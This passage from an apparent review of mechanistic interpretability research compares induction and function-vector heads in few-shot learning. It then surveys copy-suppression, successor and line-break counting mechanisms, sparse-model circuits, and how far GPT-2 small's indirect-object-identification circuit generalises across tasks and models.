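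Because the second version spares the shared heads, if a head uses induction-like matching to work out the task, it counts that head's contribution towards function-vector heads rather than induction. Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads, for example, were largely function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt's result is strong evidence that heads that mainly do *literal* induction are not the main source of few-shot learning, but it is weaker evidence against the fuzzy version of the hypothesis.

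### Does few-shot learning need induction heads to develop first?

Induction heads could still be necessary during training, even if the finished model hardly needs them for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt traced the training of seven models, in which induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which later fell, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, and proposed suppressing induction heads during training to test this.

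Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text but ignored its errors wherever induction could have given the right token. If "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared, for example, the model got no training signal for predicting "Dursley" after a later "Mrs". This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. The smaller amount of training signal did not cause this drop, since copying accuracy at step 5,000 was 93.5% when the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, compared with 93.7% with normal training and 13.3% with their method.

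The new model was still capable of abstractive learning, averaging 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so an example in the prompt may happen to contain the right one. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the normal model's accuracy fell to 15.1%, while the new model scored 22.1%. The normal model had apparently gained some of its accuracy by copying, which may have hurt it when no example contained the right answer.

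This is the best evidence that few-shot learning of new answers doesn't depend on the sudden formation of induction heads. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, though, and accuracy was low in both. The new model also kept some ability to copy, so a few weak induction heads might have helped the other mechanisms develop.

The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. It rose suddenly in the normal model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but seemed to get worse over training in the new one. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden rise in the normal model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden rise therefore seems to reflect copying rather than in-context learning in general.

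### Effects later in a text

Copying matters most at positions with more preceding text to copy from. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) measured this position by position in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They compared three models in the 3-billion-parameter class, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. A "grown" model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle layers until it had 36. A "looped" model had 28 layers but ran eight of them twice.

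When removing one kind of head, the researchers spared the top heads of the other kind, as Yin and Steinhardt had. Removing the top 9% of heads by function-vector score raised the loss by a roughly constant amount after the early part of the text. Removing the top 9% by induction score raised it by an amount that kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens. In the grown and looped models, this increase eventually exceeded the increase from removing function-vector heads. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more throughout.

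Even so, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did in all three models. Suppose, for example, that removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 nats at the 50th and 0.15 at the 500th. Removing function-vector heads then raises the loss more at both positions but leaves the difference between them unchanged, while removing induction heads reduces the difference by 0.10 nats. The measure that led Olsson and colleagues to their hypothesis therefore favours any mechanism whose benefit grows with position.

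On few-shot tasks, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads in all three models. But removing larger shares of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. This may reflect how the grown model acquired its heads. Its 12 strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from two of those four. So how much induction heads matter depends partly on architecture, even among models trained on identical data.

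### Recalling a list in order

If induction heads mostly contribute copying, removing them should do the most damage when a model has to repeat a list. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of moving correctly from one letter to the next was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 without the top 50 induction heads and to 0.90 without 50 random heads.

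The contrast was less clear in other comparisons. The same model scored only 0.12 with 100 induction heads removed and 0.21 with 100 random heads removed. In the version without instruction tuning, removing 25 random heads hurt performance slightly more than removing 25 induction heads. Mistral and Gemma never learned the task reliably, so the result covers only the Llama and Qwen models.

A second test used 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. The instruction-tuned Mistral gave the word that had originally followed it a probability of 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads raised the probability to 6.9%, perhaps because some of those heads normally suppress copying. Llama gave the correct word a probability of only about 0.1% before any heads were removed, although it could copy lists almost perfectly.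 A single repeated word may be too little evidence that the model should copy.

### What an ablation leaves behind

The size of these results depends on how heads are removed. Bajaj and colleagues mostly removed a head's output. When they instead made the head attend evenly to all positions, the preference for the next word fell less. But Yin and Steinhardt got the same ranking of induction and function-vector heads with each of three ablation methods, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the main disagreement.

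The choice of which heads to remove matters more. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads by how their weights connect and measured how much a model benefits from having seen a random sequence before. The five heads that behaved most clearly like induction heads accounted for 60.8% of the benefit. Removing the whole group they belonged to eliminated almost all of it, although the other heads in the group had very little effect when tested individually. Studies that remove only the top-scoring heads can therefore underestimate how much a model relies on induction. In larger models, the group sometimes included more than half the heads in a layer, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to induction heads in particular.

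Other parts of the model also contribute. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from a 70-million-parameter model lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identifies some candidate function-vector heads that make the correct answer less likely, so removing the whole group measures only their net effect. The drops in accuracy from different ablations therefore can't be added up into a single share of in-context learning.

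## Which other copying, ordering and counting mechanisms recur across models?

Some heads lower the probability of tokens that other parts of the model have promoted, which is useful because copying earlier text is often a mistake. After "All's fair in love and", a model may tend to repeat "love", although the right word is "war". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that a head in GPT-2 small corrects such errors. Other mechanisms, which researchers have described as short algorithms, step through ordered lists or count characters and brackets.

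### Copy suppression

The head is 10.7 (layer 10, head 7). Its rule has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends back to that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

This head's query represents the token that the model is about to predict, rather than the current token as in an induction head. It can do so because the residual stream at layer 10 already holds a provisional prediction. Researchers can read that prediction by applying the unembedding matrix at this layer instead of after the final one, a method called the logit lens.

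McDougall and colleagues first checked the rule against the weights. For the QK circuit, they used each token's unembedding vector as a query ("the model predicts *love* here") and the first MLP's output for each token as a key ("this token is *love*"). For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a token's query matched its own key better than any other token's key. For the OV circuit, they calculated which logits the head would lower if it attended to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten lowered most.

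They then removed everything the head does except follow the rule. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that token's own logit. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the output from the others with its mean. They measured the result by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Let *D*_rule be the average divergence from the normal model when only the rule remains, and *D*_removed the average when the mean replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the logits. The share of the head's effect that the rule explains is then

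$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{rule}}}{D_{\mathrm{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Other ways of measuring the share give quite different answers:

| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, main test | 76.9% |
| Net effect on the loss | 82% |
| Size of the change in loss, whether up or down | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recomputed only from how strongly the model predicts each token | 25% |
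| The same, with related words included and an adjustment learned for each token | 61% |

The main test is also fairly lenient, because it preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last few layers, although head 10.7 scored highest. The rule seems to describe the head's main function, but it doesn't specify exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and the 25% result shows that the head's attention depends on more than the predicted token.

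The three-step rule passes the renaming test, but the trained head doesn't follow it consistently. The head barely suppresses function words such as "of" and "the", and it sometimes suppresses a related token more than the one it attends to. When it attends to "prisons", for instance, it mostly suppresses "prison". Some related tokens differ only in a capital letter or a space, but others are plurals or verb forms, which depend on grammar, so the head's behaviour is not entirely algorithmic.

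The evidence from other models is weaker. In GPT-2 medium, the test of the QK circuit picked out two of the three heads that most lowered the right answer's score in a name-identification task. Heads in Pythia, a family of open models, also suppress copying, but less strongly. Across several models, heads that suppressed names also tended to suppress the induction prediction on repeated random tokens, which suggests that they follow a general rule. But McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in these models.

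### Successor heads

Some heads promote the next item in a list, so that attending to "Monday" makes "Tuesday" more likely. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified them from their weights. They passed each token *t* through the embedding matrix, the first MLP, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{logits}(t) = W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,t)$$

Gould and colleagues called a head a successor head if, for more than half of all the tokens in eight lists, it gave the token's successor a higher logit than anything else in the same list. The lists were numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals ("first", "second"), days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters.

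"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" reports successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. These heads are widespread but not universal, since GPT-2 Large had no head that passed the paper's test. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next head.

To find out what information this head uses, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into features, on the first MLP's output. For each numeral, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor. This feature was often the same for numerals with the same last digit, such as 3, 23 and 93. The search produced ten "mod 10" features, *f*₀ to *f*₉, one for each remainder after division by ten. If the head receives only *f*₂, it promotes numerals that end in 3.

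The features also apply beyond numerals. *f*₂ is present in "32", "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe that had learned to read the last digit from numerals alone was right for 94 of 102 number words, ordinals, days, months and Roman numerals. The researchers could even edit a token's place in its list:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,\text{“fifth”}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

With a suitable scaling factor *k*, the head processes this vector as "seventh" and promotes "eighth". Such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numerals 20 to 29 when the new digit was larger than the old one, but they usually failed when it was smaller. The head promotes later items in a list more than earlier ones, and the mod 10 features don't account for this bias.

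A mod 10 feature can't distinguish 35 from 45, so the head must get the tens digit from something else. Base ten is also a poor fit for lists of other lengths. The edits didn't work for days or letters, and *f*₁ behaves like November, the eleventh month, rather than January.

Head 12.0 is polysemantic. Gould and colleagues measured where it reduced the loss in 128 passages of ordinary text, and succession accounted for 38% of the reduction. The head also completed acronyms (attending to "Defense" to help predict "OSD"), copied earlier tokens, and promoted list items beyond the next one. About 29% of the reduction fitted none of these categories. But on all 64 prompts from real numbered lists, this head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

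The head can follow the rule "go to the next item" only because training has stored the lists. The rule is algorithmic for numerals, in the same way as arithmetic, but concept-dependent for days and months, because people made those lists. Nothing about order or number in general implies that Tuesday follows Monday, so a description of the head has to include that list of days.

The algorithmic part might still be separable from the lists. Gould and colleagues proposed that the first MLP represents a token as the sum of two vectors, one for its place and one for its list, so that "February" is "second" plus "month". They trained a pair of projections to separate the two, then combined the place of one token with the list of another. The combined vector represented the intended token in every test pair. After the successor head acted on it, the result was correct 90% of the time, but only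 12.5% of the time when the place came from a Roman numeral, a type of token the projections had not been trained on. This method therefore separates place from list only partially.

### Counting characters before a line break

A language model has to count when it reads text with lines of a fixed width, such as old emails or source code. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where such lines end. If *w* is the line width, *c* the number of characters so far and ℓ the length of the next word, including any space and punctuation, the model should break the line when

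$$w - c < \ell$$

In the main example, each line holds 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take up ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the line should end. The input is a list of tokens and contains none of these numbers.

To count the characters in a line, the model uses token embeddings that carry information about how many characters each token has. In the first layer, several heads attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention left on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The OV circuits convert this into characters, at about four per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads shift their attention at different distances from the line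 break, and their outputs add up to a fairly accurate count, which heads in the second layer refine.

At each line break, the model uses a similar method, with some different heads, to find the line's width by counting the characters since the previous break. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

**Comparing.** The model represents each count as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. If it used a single direction instead, the dot product of count and width would just multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking where they match. With a curve, a head's QK circuit can rotate one count to line up with the other. In a simplified version with a single wave, the attention score from the current token to the last line break is

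$$\cos\big(\omega\,(c + \varepsilon - w)\big)$$

A "boundary head" attends most strongly when the line is ε characters short of its full width. A previous-token head uses the same method to attend one position back, but here the model first has to compute the line's current length and its full width. One boundary head is not enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several with different values of ε, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the distances.

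The model's later layers represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A single flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't and the line should break. On real data, this boundary ranked a true line break above a non-break about 91% of the time.

Interventions support this account. Removing the subspace that holds the character count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with the count from a shorter or longer line, the model's decision changed accordingly.

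The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones looked like pieces of code.

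The counting, subtraction and comparison are algorithmic, given a table of each token's length in characters, and that table concerns spelling rather than meaning. But the behaviour also has inputs that depend on concepts. The model needs a prediction of the next word, which can depend on anything in the text, and the "@@" error shows that even where the count starts depends partly on a human convention.

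Even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters can predict line breaks in text of this kind, so the behaviour is common. The mechanism is less clearly shared. Gurnee and colleagues published maps of the features involved in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, but analysed the geometry only in Haiku.

### Circuits in networks trained to be readable

Gurnee and colleagues had to untangle their algorithm from a densely connected model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to have fewer connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

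The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well after they replaced every other part's activation with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. They then worked out three of the smaller circuits by hand.

One circuit, with only nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP produces two signals, one that detects any opening quote and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type.

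The second decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head attends evenly to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. If *b* of *n* tokens are opening brackets, the result is proportional to

$$\frac{b}{n}$$

A later head compares this with a threshold to give a yes-or-no answer. The circuit therefore measures how common brackets are rather than how deeply the lists are nested, which allowed Gao and colleagues to predict two errors. The model closed a flat list twice when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, and it closed a very long nested list only once because the list's length diluted the average.

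The third tracks a variable's type. The code sets a variable named "current" to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model must later continue with ".add" or "+=". One head copies the name "current" to the position where the code gives the type. A later head matches the next "current" with that copy and retrieves the type. Induction heads use the same K-composition, but here the model uses the retrieved information to choose between ".add" and "+=" instead of repeating it. The researchers analysed a version of the task that always used the same variable name, so their analysis doesn't show that the match works for any name.

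All three circuits contain algorithmic steps, such as matching, averaging and comparing with a threshold. But each also relies on Python conventions, such as which symbols open a list or that sets have an ".add" method, so none is entirely algorithmic. Describing the circuits requires knowing these conventions, but not knowing about places, people or the meanings of ordinary words.

### Do dense models use the same circuits?

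Long lists, which dilute the average, also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This was one of Gao and colleagues' two main pieces of evidence that these circuits resemble those in dense models. We would expect such errors if dense models average brackets too, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

The second comes from "bridges", maps that translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. The researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model represents the same information in a form it can use, but not that it computes the information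 in the same way, especially as training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one.

The sparse circuits may also be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) used simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". That circuit had about 30 parts, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". In one pruned circuit, a head attended evenly to every token, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Drori replaced the removed parts with zeros rather than averages, and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. The problem comes from how the circuits were extracted, so it isn't evidence against sparse training itself.

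Direct comparisons have found limited overlap between circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs. The two versions' circuits shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but much of this agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even within one of OpenAI's sparse models, the circuits for differently worded versions of the same task overlap little.

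Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so some researchers start from an existing dense model instead. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use less than 0.5% of their attention connections, with only a slight rise in loss. When the retrained GPT-2 copied a string of letters, it relied on fewer heads than before, and these had the attention pattern of induction heads. The copying mechanism thus seems to survive this simplification, although retraining could have changed how it works.

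*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this retraining by approximating a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than those from rival methods at the same performance. This makes the circuits easier to inspect, but researchers still have to work out what they compute.

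A readable part also doesn't have to be algorithmic. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when individual weights matter, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. One successfully described weight matters mainly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted", and stating that rule requires knowing what the words mean.

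## How does a model identify the indirect object, and is the circuit general?

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A short rule gives the right answer: list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification and traced how GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, does it. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, including previous-token and induction heads. Other researchers have since tested it on new tasks, prompts and models, so it is one of the best cases for judging how far a circuit generalises.

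### From two Johns to Mary

The circuit works at three positions: the word after the first "John", the second "John", and the final "to".

| Kind of head | Number | Works at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "and" | First "John" | A record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "and" | Where the first "John" is |
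| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Names | A lower logit for the name attended to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly a higher logit for "Mary", if the name movers fail |

The induction heads find their target in the usual way, by matching the second "John" with the record stored at "and". On repeated text, such a head would promote "and" as the next word. In this circuit, later heads use its output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this pointer.

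The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) copy information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, where it changes the name movers' queries. This information could identify the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two signals, the researchers built prompts in which one of them pointed to the wrong name. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position did less than 8% as much. The circuit therefore compares tokens to find the repeat, but then mainly passes on the earlier copy's position.

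With "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. They also copy names in general. For more than 95% of the names tested, a name mover attending to the name would put it among the five tokens it promotes most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. One of the two negative name movers, head 10.7, works against the right answer in this task. It is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later studied.

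The step that detects the repeated name passes the renaming test, and the duplicate-token heads also attend to earlier copies of a token in strings of random tokens. The full rule does not quite pass, because it applies only to names, so "store" and "drink" are never candidates for the indirect object. Whether a token is a name seems to matter only for choosing the candidates.

### Finding and testing the circuit

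Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a method called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, so it can't show which of those parts uses the output. Path patching changes the output for only one chosen part. The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards in the same way. The replacement activations came from sentences of the same form with three different names.

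To measure the circuit's faithfulness, they mean-ablated every other head, using such three-name sentences as the reference set, and left the MLPs intact. Let *F* be the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. The full model *M* scored 3.56, and the circuit *C* came within

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

so it kept 87% of the model's preference.

This test can miss important parts. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers compensated. Before the removal, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, while others copied both names or favoured "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, made the model robust in this way, but they did not test this. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers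 came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did, although it lacked heads that can affect the answer.

A harder test is to remove the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

The gap was small when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original preference. The circuit also covers only how attention moves information. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when they were all removed.

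### The same heads on another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 24 layers. They found every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but the negative name mover behaved differently. It attends only to the second "John", so it helps by lowering the wrong name's score. It was the most important single head for the task.

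They then gave the model a task called Colored Objects. After one solved example, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask what color the pencil is. The model has to copy one of three candidates, as in the name task, but the grammar is different.

Duplicate-token and induction heads again detect a repeated word, this time "pencil". "Content gatherer" heads then collect information about the question at the final position, and mover heads copy a color. The repeat determines what the mover heads look for, rather than what they avoid as in the name task. When the researchers stopped three content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate for random guessing among the three colors. Doing the same to other heads in those layers made no difference.

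Of the 32 heads important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The Colored Objects circuit has three content gatherers instead of three inhibition heads and the negative mover. Circuits in the same model don't always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a later year shares almost no heads with its circuit for names.

The model always answered with one of the three listed colors but often chose the wrong one. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colors. The researchers therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend equally to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%, as expected, because that head makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to. Changing only the inhibition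 heads gave 81.5%, which is more informative because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the name circuit.

This repair is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colors as well as names, so "name mover" is evidently too narrow a name for the mover heads. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the task by itself, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to make the repair.

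### When both names appear twice

The three-step rule should fail if "Mary" is also repeated, because it would exclude both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not have this effect. Repeating "Mary" therefore causes more errors, as the circuit implies, but the model still gives the right answer most of the time.

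In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of "Mary".

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

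On prompts that repeat both "John" and "Mary", the original circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, but this is an artefact of the test. The original prompts repeated only "John", so the circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". Running the circuit alone replaces these heads' outputs at every other position with averages, which removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive a clear signal to avoid "John", whereas in the full model one of them divides its attention about equally between the two names.

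Nainani and colleagues restored the missing connections from the later mentions of "Mary", ten for each extra mention, which lowered the circuit's score to slightly below the model's. The expanded circuits use the same 26 heads, and the original connections make up 92% of the total with one extra mention and 85% with two. Some of this overlap was guaranteed, because the researchers only added to the original circuit. But when they repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found no important name movers or inhibition heads outside the original set, which is better evidence that the model reuses the circuit.

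The model still needs a way to choose between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found that it did better when "Mary" came first in the sentence, and that previous-token head 2.2 attended more to whichever name came first. The three-step rule doesn't depend on the order of the names, so the heads don't follow it exactly, even on this simple task.

### How often is GPT-2 small right?

Published figures for GPT-2 small on this task range from 13% to more than 99%, mostly because of differences in the measure and the model.

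Wang and colleagues tested whether the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one, as did Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, set a stricter standard by requiring the first word the model generated to be the right name. Any other word counts as a failure, even if the model gives "Mary" a much higher logit than "John".

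*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports the lowest figures and concludes that GPT-2 small can't do the task. But a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model with GPT-2's architecture trained separately on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The low figures almost certainly belong to that model rather than the one OpenAI released.

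| Source | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-2 small | Right name scores above repeated name | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-2 small | Right name scores above repeated name | 99.1% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | OpenAI's GPT-2 small | First generated word is the right name | 79.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-2 small | Average probability of the right name | 49% |
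| Xu | GPT-2 architecture, FineWeb data | Right name scores above repeated name | 57% |
| Xu | GPT-2 architecture, FineWeb data | Right name is the top prediction | 13% |

The results also depend on the wording of the prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on 7.5% of the other 255. In many of these failures, the model may have continued "the keys to" with an ordinary phrase such as "the front door" rather than the wrong name, but the scoring doesn't separate the two.

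Small models can also learn the task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that Pythia-160M finished training with an average logit difference of 3.79, slightly higher than GPT-2 small's.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit that explains how a model chooses a name should also choose the wrong name when the model does. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 884 of 100,000 prompts for which GPT-2 small wrongly chose the repeated name. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

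The first figure is less impressive than it looks, since a procedure that always chose the right name would score 100%. Circuits found by automated methods did little better on the errors, reproducing 11.4% to 41.7% of them. Errors tend to be close calls that a small disturbance can change, but the gap remained when the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers.

They then searched for omitted heads that would help. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same size reproduced a median of 29% of errors, and simply biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

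These additions account for 137 more errors, many of which depend on the object that John gives. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from "snack", leaving the rest of the computation unchanged. This corrected 107 of the 137 answers. Most of the corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, so the object seems to cause errors largely by interfering with inhibition. A second route runs through first-layer heads that change the representation of the correct name that the name movers use. This route alone was enough to reproduce 35 errors.

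The three-step rule doesn't depend on which object John gives. It describes the usual case well, but in close cases the model's computation uses other information, some of which may depend on what the words mean. Zhang and colleagues didn't identify which property of the object matters.

### Three models of similar size

In the paper on composed tasks, Xu compared three models that all rank the right name above the wrong one at least 99.6% of the time. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, because it sends the token through a few of its many MLP "experts".

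Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, then mean-ablated them. A head counted as a name mover if it attended from the last position more to the correct name than to the repeated one, and as an S-inhibition head if it attended more to the repeated name. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the correct name was the top prediction.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
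|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that each model relies mainly on a different kind of head. The models clearly differ, but the results don't show that they use three different strategies.

The models look more alike when compared by logit difference than by top prediction. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed its top prediction, but it cut the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore matter in all three models for choosing between the names. OLMoE's top prediction was often not a name, so removing heads can change its accuracy without changing which name it ranks higher.

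Redundancy can also hide a head's importance, as it does for the name movers in GPT-2 small and may do in Pythia. Removing only Pythia's name movers slightly improved its accuracy, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

Attention alone doesn't reveal what a head writes. A head that attends to "John" might steer later heads away from that name, as in GPT-2 small, or lower the logit for "John" directly, as the negative mover in GPT-2 medium does. Xu's selection method can't distinguish these two effects. The paper also covers only one training run of each model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

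### Can one head carry the whole task?

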